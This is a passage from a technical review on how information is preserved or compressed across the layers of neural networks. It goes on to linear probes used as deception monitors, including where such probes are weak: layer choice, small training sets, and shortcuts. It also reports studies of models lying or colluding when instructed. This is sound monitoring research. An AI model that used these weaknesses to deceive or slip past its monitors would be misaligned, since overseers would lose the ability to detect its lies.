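$Y$ is the category, $S$ is the input, and $R$ is the activations in the last layer before the output. $H(Y \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the category that remains given the whole input, as with a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. The mutual information $I(Y;R)$ is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the category, so the bracketed term is the information about the category lost between the input and that layer. The last term measures how badly the output layer reads the remaining information. Training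 cannot change the first term, so the hidden layers can lower the loss only by preserving information about the category or making it easier for the output layer to read.

When the layer is wide, the noise is weak and there are few relevant features, the bracketed term splits again, into two parts. The first is the information missing from the features the network has found. The second is the coding loss from the one-dimensional case, with matrices in place of the two Fisher informations.

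For two categories, the matrix is

$$F_{\text{cat}}(x) = P(1-P)\,\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\mathsf T}$$

where $L$ is the log odds and $\nabla L$ is the direction in which they change fastest. This matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so at each point a single direction, straight across the boundary, matters for the task. The formula gives a network no reason to be sensitive in any other direction, but no reason to erase those directions either, unless sensitivity is scarce.

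Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that the greatest stretching is usually slightly to one side of the boundary, rather than exactly at it as they had expected. The factor $P(1-P)$ peaks at the boundary, but if one category is more spread out than the other, the log odds keep getting steeper on one side, and the product peaks there. The shift is typically small and matters mainly to a researcher who takes the point of greatest stretching as the exact location of a decision boundary.

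The proof describes the optimal code for a known distribution of inputs, but it does not show that gradient descent finds this code from a finite number of examples. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2023) list this as an open problem in *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning*, along with noise that is correlated between units. The theory seems to hold up in practice. In a trained digit classifier, they found that the Fisher information peaked at the boundary and behaved much like cosine distance, which supports the use of distances in their earlier experiments. The loss depends on the hidden layers only through the last one, so the gradual increase with depth is an experimental finding rather than a consequence of the theorem.

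In a language model, the categories in the cross-entropy loss are next tokens, so the theory predicts stretching where next-token probabilities change quickly, which is not necessarily where honesty changes. The final layer's vector is used only to predict the next token, while a middle layer's vector also feeds attention at later positions, where a difference in honesty may matter. This argument suggests that a distinction that affects only later words is more likely to be preserved in the middle of the network than at the end.

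Measurements from the middle layers of ten language models fit this. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) identified the 128 directions in which small changes to the activations most affect the prediction loss. Those directions contained roughly as much of the distance between prompts as 128 random directions would, or about 18% in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. If a layer kept mainly what matters for the next token, they would contain much more. Most of what distinguishes one prompt from another therefore has little immediate effect on the next token. The result is less certain for the larger models, because Bell estimated their directions from only 200 examples, and different halves of the data gave different directions.

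### The data-processing inequality

Compression makes representations more similar, but it doesn't show that information is gone. On that question there is a classical result, the data-processing inequality. If each layer computes its activations from the previous layer alone, then for any label $Y$,

$$I(Y;R^1) \ge I(Y;R^2) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;R^L)$$

where $R^\ell$ stands for all the activations in layer $\ell$. Anybody who has the activations of layer 20 could compute those of layer 21, so layer 21 cannot reveal anything that layer 20 does not.

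In a language model, this holds for the activations at all positions together. A single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from earlier positions. In the flag game, the vector at the question mark that ends the user's message is at first the same for rivals and allies. A probe there cannot distinguish them until attention brings in the word "rival". This does not violate the inequality, because the layer below already contained the word a few positions earlier. A vector in layer 21 is limited to the information in all the layer-20 vectors up to and including its position.

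The inequality also gives only an upper bound, so a deep layer need not lose anything. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a model's representation of a sentence can contain no more information about a label, such as a word's part of speech, than the sentence itself. It contains exactly as much if different sentences always have different representations. Depth therefore destroys information about the input if and only if two different prompts can end up with the same vector.

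### Different prompts, different vectors

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in almost every model of the standard design, different prompts produce different final vectors at the last position. A map that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their final vectors as a function $D(\theta)$ of the model's weights $\theta$. Each component of the model is analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Unless an analytic function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set without volume, much as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. So they only need one choice of weights for which $D$ is above zero, and they construct it by making an attention head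 attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different final vectors with probability one. Training preserves this because a gradient step cannot map a region with volume into a set without volume. The vocabulary and context length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds for all of them at once.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, a finite number of training steps and real numbers of unlimited precision. Someone could also deliberately build a model that breaks the result, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to each layer separately and notes that the guarantee doesn't cover training with clipped gradients or low-precision updates. Real training often uses both, so the experiments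 matter as much as the theorem.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no collision in any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. The vectors also grow longer with depth, so these larger distances don't show that deeper layers separate prompts better. When von Strauss divided the distances between vectors by their average length, the results were roughly stable across layers. He found no collisions until he rounded the activations to 4 bits, which produced a few, mostly in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead and still found none.

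By the theorem, the final vector determines the prompt, and the prompt determines every activation in every layer. A decoder with unlimited time could therefore work out the prompt from the final vector, run the model again and read any activation in layer 20. It could also start from the output probabilities, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity result to them. Under the theorem's assumptions, no layer destroys information about the input, and the first loss comes when the model picks a single token.

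### Recovering the text

In practice, recovering the prompt is easy with a layer's vectors from every position and very hard with a vector from only one. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the vectors from every position. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token fixed and finds the second the same way, and so on, using gradients to try likely candidates first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in an average of 28 seconds each. Recovery from deeper layers was only slightly slower.

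Such methods can fail because of the search rather than because information is missing. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2's last layer. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together.

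Recovering the prompt is harder for a monitor that reads only one vector. The theorem guarantees that the last vector identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work the problem of reading the prompt from it efficiently. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained large decoders to do this. From the final vector of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, a decoder recovered about 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts and about 5% in 512-token texts. For a small transformer at 512 tokens, training on next-token prediction raised recovery only from 4.7% to 5.0%. Training the same kind of model to reproduce its input raised recovery to 33.5%, so the decoder could recover much more when the vector held the text in a suitable form.

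Badger concludes that language models retain little information about their input, while Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that they retain all of it. Both are right, because they mean different things by information. Badger counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a realistic amount of computing, which in these experiments is about a day on one modern GPU.

Bell's results suggest that the prompt survives in more than the last decimal places, at least in middle layers. Bell added noise to a single vector and had an attacker who knew the noise distribution try to pick the right prompt from a list of candidates. None of 1,536 noise settings hid the prompt moderately well while leaving the model's predictions moderately intact. Picking from a list is much easier than reconstructing text from scratch, but it is closer to a monitor's task, which is to choose between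 a few labels.

### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that fits this situation. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key gets nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader can use:

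$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$ is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in the family can achieve when given $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can achieve without $R$. If the family includes every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If it includes only linear probes, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$ is the logistic loss of the best probe. With two equally common labels, the best probe that ignores the activations has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so a layer where the best linear probe has a loss of 0.20 has about 0.49 nats of linearly usable information.

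Usable information can increase with depth, because a layer can do computation that the probe would otherwise have to do. In the simplified flag game, a layer contains only the answer that the model is about to give and whether the user is a rival. These two facts determine the flag completely, so the mutual information is 0.69 if all four combinations are equally common. The best linear probe does no better than chance, so the linearly usable information is 0. If the next layer combined the two facts into the flag's value, the usable information would rise to 0.69 with no change in the mutual information. A later layer could also undo this. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

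The amount of training data matters, as does the family of probes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines the information that a learner can extract from a limited number of examples, and proves that this quantity does not obey the data-processing inequality either. This definition probably fits deception monitors best, because their builders may have only a few hundred labelled lies.

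Comparisons between layers also depend on how much could be predicted without the layer. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures how much a layer adds to a baseline by comparing a probe that sees only the baseline with one that sees both. The baseline in its case study was the identity of the word, which is a good predictor of part of speech. After accounting for word identity, the paper found that part of speech and similar properties remain accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. Early layers had looked better partly because they still represented the word itself. A probe for harmful intent could likewise score well on early layers by detecting words such as "bomb" rather than intent.

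So saying that a layer has discarded a distinction can only mean that a given kind of probe, trained on a given amount of data, can no longer recover it at a given position. A stronger probe or more data might still recover it.

### When compression hurts a probe

Whether compression makes a distinction unusable depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread around it. Suppose a probe's scores for two groups, such as evasions and outright lies, follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Then $d'$ is the gap between the two averages divided by that standard deviation. The difference between one random score from each group has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so

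$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| Gap between averages | Spread | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.92 |

If a later layer shrinks the gap from 1.0 to 0.2 without changing the spread, a good probe becomes a poor one. If the layer shrinks both by a factor of five, no information is lost, because a probe with weights five times as large works as well as before.

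A deployed language model usually adds no random noise to its activations, so the spread comes mainly from variation in other features. Two lies differ in topic, length and tone, and some of that variation falls along the direction that the probe reads. A probe can often subtract it. Suppose one number has the gap of 0.2 and the spread of 0.5, and a second number has the same spread, no gap and a correlation of 0.98 with the first within each group. Subtracting 0.98 times the second number from the first removes most of the spread and brings AUROC from 0.61 back up to 0.92. But a residual stream of 4,096 numbers has at most 4,096 independent directions, so if the model represents more features than that, some of the variation will remain.

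The probe has to learn from examples what to subtract, so a small training set is the second source of error. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 examples perfectly, including a random one. With only a few hundred lies to train on, it can pick up accidental differences instead of a faint but real one. Xu and colleagues' bound on the error in estimating usable information for linear predictors shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many. Most researchers also penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. Unless they rescale the activations first, this penalty makes it harder for the probe to learn compressed distinctions, which need large weights.

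Numerical precision is a smaller problem, but it gets worse with depth. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits. Neighbouring values are 0.008 apart near 1 and 0.5 apart near 100. As the vectors grow longer in later layers, a difference of fixed size in any one number can become smaller than this gap. A probe that adds up thousands of numbers averages out much of the rounding error, and von Strauss found no collisions in models running in bfloat16. Rounding stored activations to 4 bits to save memory is riskier, especially in the deepest layers, where he did find collisions.

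## Category geometry measured inside language models

Distances between activations can show whether the stretching that the theory predicts occurs in language models, and Cacioli has made the most direct attempt to measure it. The test case is the step from 9 to 10, which is the same size as the step from 8 to 9 but crosses into a new category, two-digit numbers.

### A jump between 9 and 10

Cacioli put each whole number from 4 to 20 into four sentences like "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and ran six open models on them. The models have 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. At each layer, Cacioli averaged the four vectors for each number and measured the cosine distance between the averages for each pair of numbers, which gives 136 distances.

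The main analysis compares these distances with two predictions. In the first, the distance between two numbers depends only on their sizes, on a logarithmic scale:

$$d_{ij} = |\ln x_i - \ln x_j|$$

The second prediction adds 1 to the distance whenever the two numbers are on opposite sides of the boundary. By size alone, 9 and 10 are 0.105 apart, a little closer than 8 and 9. With the boundary term, they are 1.105 apart. That is further than any two numbers with the same number of digits, the most distant of which, 4 and 9, are 0.81 apart. Cacioli scored each prediction by its rank correlation with the measured distances, which compares only their order and equals 1 if the orders match. This makes the second prediction quite extreme, since it ranks all 66 pairs that cross the boundary as further apart than any of the 70 pairs that don't.

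The boundary prediction fitted better in all six models, at every layer Cacioli calls "primary", but the margin was small. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct the best correlation rose from 0.921 to 0.940, and the average gain per model ranged from 0.023 to 0.087. In a second test, which used numbers from 70 to 130 with the boundary at 100, the gains were 0.162 to 0.476. Cacioli attributes the larger effect to a bigger change in how the numbers are written. The narrower range of sizes may also contribute, because size explains less of the variation and the boundary can explain more. The largest number in this test is less than twice the smallest, compared with five times in the first test.

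In a regression that accounted for size, the boundary explained a further 5% of the variation in distances in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 27% in Phi, averaged over the primary layers, with the other models in between. Cacioli reports that this effect was statistically significant at every primary layer, but 136 distances between only 17 numbers are not independent, so an ordinary significance test overstates the certainty. The simplest measurement, which is probably the most convincing, compares the distances between neighbouring numbers. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average for other neighbours, although that step is only about 5% longer than average on the logarithmic scale. At 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07.

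Compression within categories is the part of categorical perception that would harm a monitor, and these results show little sign of it. In five of the six models, adding a constant to every distance across the boundary fitted the data better than multiplying those distances by a constant at most of the primary layers. A model would produce this pattern if it kept its ordinary representation of size and also recorded the number of digits along a separate direction. That extra direction would not make numbers with the same number of digits harder to tell apart. Cacioli similarly concludes that the boundary adds information to the geometry without distorting what is already there.

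### Which layers show it

Cacioli does not define the primary layers, but their counts and labels fit the middle half of each network, or layers 8 to 24 in a 32-layer model. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a companion study of number size, uses the same term for layers 16 to 31, the upper half. A win at every primary layer therefore covers only part of the network.

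Cacioli gives conflicting accounts of the remaining layers. The boundary effect is described in the results as absent from early and late layers in all models, but in the discussion as strengthening with depth. Only the second account would match Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's finding that the effect in image classifiers was strongest in the last hidden layers. If the first is right, the representations a probe reads would be less warped in the last layers of the language models than in the middle layers.

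Unlike the image experiments, this study included no untrained network for comparison. Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found nearly the same warping in both. So the effect exists by the end of pretraining, but some of it might exist before any training because 9 and 10 enter the network as different strings.

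### Written form and meaning

Cacioli ran the same analysis with an imaginary boundary at 15, and the prediction based on size alone did better in all six models. The result was less clear with an imaginary boundary at 150, where the boundary prediction did better by 0.012 to 0.042. Those gains are far smaller than the ones at 100, but in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the gain at 150 was 0.017, compared with 0.023 at the real boundary at 10. Cacioli suspects that some of the effect at 100 extends into the higher range.

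A further control used 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt gave their order, an arbitrary boundary in the sequence improved the fit by 0.004 to 0.017. Gains of 0.01 or 0.02 may therefore mean very little. The effect at 100 and the long step from 9 to 10 are much better evidence.

The most important control for monitoring used temperatures from −20 to 100°C, with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. This boundary depends on meaning, since 21 and 23 have the same number of digits and every model splits them into the same number of tokens. On average, the boundary prediction fitted worse than the continuous prediction in all six models. It fitted better at none of the primary layers in three models, at one layer in each of two others, and at 4 of 15 in Qwen.

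The warping thus followed the written form of the numbers. It did not require a change in the number of tokens, because Llama showed the effect while representing both 9 and 10 as single tokens. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that models' judgements of similarity between numbers blend numerical closeness with similarity between the digit strings. In the companion study, Cacioli found that models' internal representations of durations and distances were more alike for quantities in the same unit than for equal quantities in different units, so "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" are further apart than their meaning suggests.

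One null result with temperatures does not show that categories of meaning never warp a model's representations. Hot and cold have no sharp boundary, as Cacioli points out, and a grammatical category such as singular and plural would be a harder test. The test could also miss a weak effect because its boundary term is fixed. Representations that are slightly stretched at 22°C could still fit the continuous prediction better. In four of the six models, the boundary prediction did less badly at 22°C than in a control range with no boundary, which might reflect a weak effect of the category or just a difference between the ranges. The theory also predicts stretching where next-token probabilities change quickly, and in many sentences about a temperature, crossing from cold to hot may not change those probabilities much.

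Still, honesty is much more like the distinction between hot and cold than like the number of digits, because an honest reply and a lie can have the same length and nearly the same words. The clearest evidence of categorical perception in language models therefore comes from categories like digit count, which matter least to a deception monitor.

### Warping without a name for the category

Some models showed the warping but could not classify numbers by digit count. Cacioli asked the five instruction-tuned models whether each number had one digit or two, and presented the options in both orders to cancel any preference for the first. Gemma's answers switched sharply at 10, and Qwen's at 11 or 12. Llama's never switched, while Mistral's and Phi's stayed near 50%. Models that switched more sharply did not show stronger warping. Cacioli concludes that the warping doesn't depend on explicit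 knowledge of the category.

The failures may reflect the multiple-choice format more than a lack of knowledge. When Cacioli asked which of two numerals was larger, Mistral was right at least 99.9% of the time. On the same kind of question in the companion study, it scored 50% because it chose by the position of the option. A model this sensitive to the prompt could well represent how many digits a number has and fail to report it. Similarly, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) finds that models are poor at picking the larger of two numbers in different notations, even when a probe can read the answer from their activations.

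The near-perfect accuracy on numerals also prevented the standard test of categorical perception, which needs some wrong answers to show that discrimination improves at the boundary. Cacioli instead measured confidence, using the gap between the model's logits for the two options. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap averaged 8.39 for pairs that crossed the boundary and 7.77 for pairs that didn't, after matching for distance on the logarithmic scale. Five of the six models showed a statistically significant difference in this direction. The difference appeared mainly for numbers that were fairly far apart, whereas people usually show the effect with items that are hard to tell apart.

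### Changing the category direction

Cacioli also tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses the category when it compares numbers. At each of five layers, Cacioli trained a linear probe to separate numbers below 10 from the rest, added a vector along the probe's direction to the activations, and measured the change in the model's confidence. Cacioli then repeated this with ten random directions for comparison. The last two columns of the table below are derived from the reported changes.

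| Layer | Relative depth | Change, category direction | Change, random directions | Category ÷ random | Layer 5 change ÷ this layer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.621 | 0.009 | about 70 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.242 | 0.006 | about 40 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.002 | about 10 | 34.5 |
| 23 | 0.72 | 0.058 | 0.002 | about 30 | 10.7 |
| 27 | 0.84 | 0.010 | 0.001 | about 10 | 62 |

Cacioli's text says the change shrinks roughly 60-fold from layer 5 to layer 16, but the reported values give a 34.5-fold drop. The 60-fold figure probably comes from layer 27. The sizes alone also don't show that the change at layer 5 raised the model's confidence while the change at layer 8 lowered it. Even the largest change is less than a tenth of the typical gap of about 8 between the two options.

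Cacioli concludes from these results that the network processes the category in early layers, and that the later layers, where the geometry is clearest, are "causally inert". The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second, because at layer 23, close to where the geometry is strongest, the category direction still had about 30 times the effect of a random direction.

The method probably also exaggerates the decline. Cacioli set the size of the added vector by the size of the probe's weights. Activations grow with depth, so a probe at a later layer can separate the same numbers with smaller weights, which would make the added vector smaller where the activations are larger. The effect of random directions also fell more than fourfold between layers 5 and 16. An edit at layer 5 has 27 later layers in which to affect the answer, compared with 9 for an edit at layer 23.

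The probes are another weak point, because a probe with 4,096 weights can separate 17 averaged vectors perfectly in countless ways. The probes perfectly separated them at every primary layer, so the direction Cacioli used was one of many that fit equally well, although it tended to agree with the main direction of variation among the numbers. The same problem affects the companion study, in which Cacioli shifted activations along a direction for number size. In Llama, this had 4.1 times the effect of a random direction at layer 5 and 1.2 times at layer 23. In Mistral, the ratio fell only from 2.9 at layer 13 to 2.3 at layer 22, so the sharp contrast between early and late layers may be specific to Llama.

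This evidence comes from one author, who tested small models on a handful of sentences and intervened on the category only in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The result is a good reason not to assume that the layer with the clearest geometry is the one the model relies on, but it is too limited to show where larger models use any category.

### Compression in the middle of the network

Broader studies of depth measure a different kind of compression. Skean and colleagues used each layer's activations for embedding tasks, which involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. The best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average, depending on the model, and was often near the middle of the network.

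To explain this, Skean and colleagues measured how varied the token vectors in a single prompt are. They take the dot product of every two token vectors, find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting table, and compute

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Prompt entropy is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, for four vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, and 0 if all four point the same way. In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, prompt entropy dips in the middle layers, and the dip gets deeper in larger models and with more training. Skean and colleagues propose that the middle layers perform well because they discard noise and keep the content.

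The comparison with image models may explain why results from image classifiers transfer poorly. In four image transformers that do not predict images piece by piece, accuracy kept rising toward the last layers. A fifth predicts the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked and entropy dipped in the middle layers. So where accuracy peaks seems to depend more on the training objective than on whether the input is text or images.

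Prompt entropy measures how similar the tokens of one prompt are to one another, so low prompt entropy is not the same as within-category compression. A deception probe has to separate one prompt from another, and honest and deceptive prompts could move further apart even as the vectors within every prompt became more alike. A single very long vector can also lower the entropy. If one of four perpendicular vectors is a hundred times as long as the others, the entropy falls from 1.39 to about 0.003, although the other three are as distinct as before.

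In a newer study, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the most compressed layers are best. They tested whether layers group texts by meaning or by wording. Each test compares an original text, a paraphrase, and a lookalike that shares most of the original's words but means something else. The original might be "the dog chased the cat", the paraphrase "the cat ran from the dog that was after it", and the lookalike "the cat chased the dog". A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the lookalike. A layer with random distances would pass a third of the time.

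Rizwan and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 confused meaning with wording most at depths of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, where prompt entropy was also lowest. Performance on embedding tasks such as classification and retrieval also dipped at these depths, then recovered. The best layers were usually among the last few, but not always the very last. Even in the best layers, the models often mistook similarly worded text for a paraphrase when only an attribute or a relation had changed.

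Linear probes for the identity of the input token also did worst around the middle. Wording can therefore dominate the distances even at layers where probes are poor at identifying the exact word. Prompt entropy doesn't fully explain the dip either, because the dip also appeared in a model with bidirectional attention, where entropy stayed roughly constant with depth.

Both groups agree that the last layer is often not the best, but they disagree about how far back to go. Rizwan and colleagues have the stronger case on compression, since they measured entropy, wording and task performance in the same models and found that entropy was lowest at a depth that doesn't fit Skean and colleagues' account. But performance did not dip in every kind of task. It was flat across depth for reranking and mostly improved for clustering, so there may be no single depth that is best for all uses.

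A poor score at the last layer also may not mean that the information is gone. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) compared layers in four models on five classification tasks. The best single layer beat the last one in all 20 combinations of model and task, by 1.5 to 22.9 percentage points. But a small neural network trained on the last layer beat the best single layer, read in the standard way, in 19 of the 20. For Llama-3-8B on a task with 77 kinds of banking question, accuracy was 68% for the last layer, 72% for the best layer and 87% for the last layer with the small network. The methods may also differ in how much training the readout received, so the network's flexibility may not explain the whole gain, but most of the information that seemed lost was still in the last layer.

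The scaling of activations can change a comparison between layers. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained probes to recognise 16 kinds of task from 215 prompts, then ranked the tasks by how early in the network the probes could recognise them. Spatial navigation and logical reasoning came earlier than some others. The ranking from standardised activations correlated at only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations, and at 0.101 with the ranking after every vector was scaled to the same length. Bouwens therefore draws conclusions only about early, middle and late layers.

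### Degrees of truth and harm

No published study appears to have varied truth, harm or honesty in small steps and measured the distances between the steps at each layer. That experiment would be the direct equivalent of the series from /ba/ to /da/. Without it, nobody knows whether language models compress differences within these categories.

The closest work either sorts statements into separate categories or measures something else. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds a third label to its probes for statements that are neither true nor false, but this label is still a category, not a degree. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of directions, from those that track truth in many domains to those that track it in only one.

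*Think Before You Lie* (2026) comes closer by measuring how tightly honest and deceptive reasoning cluster. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model, the average similarity was 0.96 between two honest pieces of reasoning and 0.87 between two deceptive ones. In the last layer, blending the activations of two honest runs kept the model honest in all 294 trials, while blending two deceptive runs kept it deceptive in only 146 of 294. So deception in this model does not look like one compact category. The difference in similarity almost vanished in Gemma 3 4B, at 0.95 against 0.94, so it may not hold for other models.

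A proper test would need a series of statements that become gradually more false, which is harder to construct than a series of sounds. One option is to vary the size of an error. The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall, so the statements could give its height as 331 metres, then 350, then 500. The heights would have to stay below 1,000, because the extra digit could cause a jump unrelated to truth.

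## Deception probes tested layer by layer

Most researchers who compare layers have tested whether a probe can tell honest text from deceptive text, rather than whether it can distinguish degrees of falsehood. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Caught in the Act* for six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and marketing, and had it argue for either a right or a wrong answer. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could tell from the vector at the argument's last token which kind of answer the model had argued for.

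The probes' accuracy was about 50%, or chance, in the early layers. It peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and declined slightly after that. On the smallest models, the probes stayed below 70% even at the best layer. They reached about 80% on ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and about 90% on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning.

The labels show only that a model argued for a wrong answer, not that it knew the answer was wrong. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture true deception, and the probe may instead detect false content. Small models were also worse at producing deceptive responses. An evaluator counted 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest, so some of the effect of size may come from the small models' less clear-cut examples.

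Boxo and colleagues also removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two of the larger ones. So at a good layer, many directions separate the two kinds of argument, and the training examples determine which one a probe learns. The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal when the probe is used on a different kind of lie.

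An earlier study, *Localizing Lying in Llama*, compared layers in Llama-2-70b-chat after instructing it to lie. Probing, erasing the concept from the activations, and patching (copying activations from one run into another) all pointed to the same five layers. Changing 46 attention heads, less than 1% of the total, made the lying model answer honestly. This is better evidence than probe accuracy because it shows the model used these parts to lie, but it covers only instructed lies.

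The best-known deception probe reads an earlier layer than Boxo and colleagues' results suggest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe for Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 22 of 80 (depth 0.28) and had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced that probe, then searched for the best layer for similar probes in two other models. It selected layer 47 of 64 in Qwen3 32B (depth 0.73) and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3 VL 8B (depth 0.56).

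Later results leave it unclear how much the choice of layer mattered in Llama-3.3-70B. Al Zami and colleagues' probe ranked one kind of lie almost backwards at layer 20 but well at layer 40. In a broad comparison of probes on the same model, however, the layer explained only 5.8% of the variation in their scores. These results can both be right, because an average over many probes can hide a large effect on one kind of lie.

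### How a sweep flatters the winning layer

If the same examples are used to choose a layer and to score it, the winning layer will look better than it is. Suppose a probe is useless at every layer, with a true AUROC of 0.5, and a researcher tests it on 50 lies and 50 honest replies. Chance alone gives each layer's score a standard error of about 0.06. The best of $k$ independent layers has an expected score of about

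$$\mathbb{E}[\max A] \approx A + z_k \cdot \text{SE}$$

where $A$ is the true AUROC, SE is the standard error, and $z_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.43 for 80.

Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so a sweep of 80 layers may amount to only about ten independent tests. Even then, the useless probe's best layer would score about 0.59 on average. With 5,000 lies and 5,000 honest replies, that average would fall to about 0.51. Trying several prompts at each layer makes the search larger. The search in Qwen3 32B covered ten instructions at each of 64 layers, or 640 combinations.

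Which layer scores best can also be nearly arbitrary. In *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal*, a linear probe was used to detect which agents running on Llama-3.1-8B had instructions to collude. AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66, with similar scores across layers and heavily overlapping confidence intervals. One layer will still score highest in a sweep like this, but there is little reason to expect the same layer to score highest again. When the test held out whole scenarios, AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.60.

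Boxo and colleagues' peak occurred at about the same depth in models of different sizes, which makes it less likely to be due to chance. The exact accuracy at the peak is less reliable than its approximate depth.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* shows how much this can matter when choosing prompts rather than layers. Its baseline probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The mean rose to 0.721 with a single prompt chosen on separate validation examples, and to 0.797 when the best prompt for each dataset was chosen after seeing the results.

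Some of that last gain is real, since different lies may need different probes, but some of it is luck. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time. That is far more than the 6% expected by chance, but the best probe still differed between halves more than half the time. Al Zami and colleagues acknowledge this problem by labelling two of the layers in their results as chosen after seeing the scores.

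### A perfect score in the first layers

Separate test examples protect against luck, but not against a shortcut that works throughout the dataset. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) provides an extreme case. Zolfaghari trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then tested whether a linear probe could tell the two copies' activations apart.

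AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the models, and 0.9997 at layer 23 in the fifth, Pythia-1.4B. The probes were also well calibrated at these layers, meaning their predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a deception monitor could read the earliest layers of the network.

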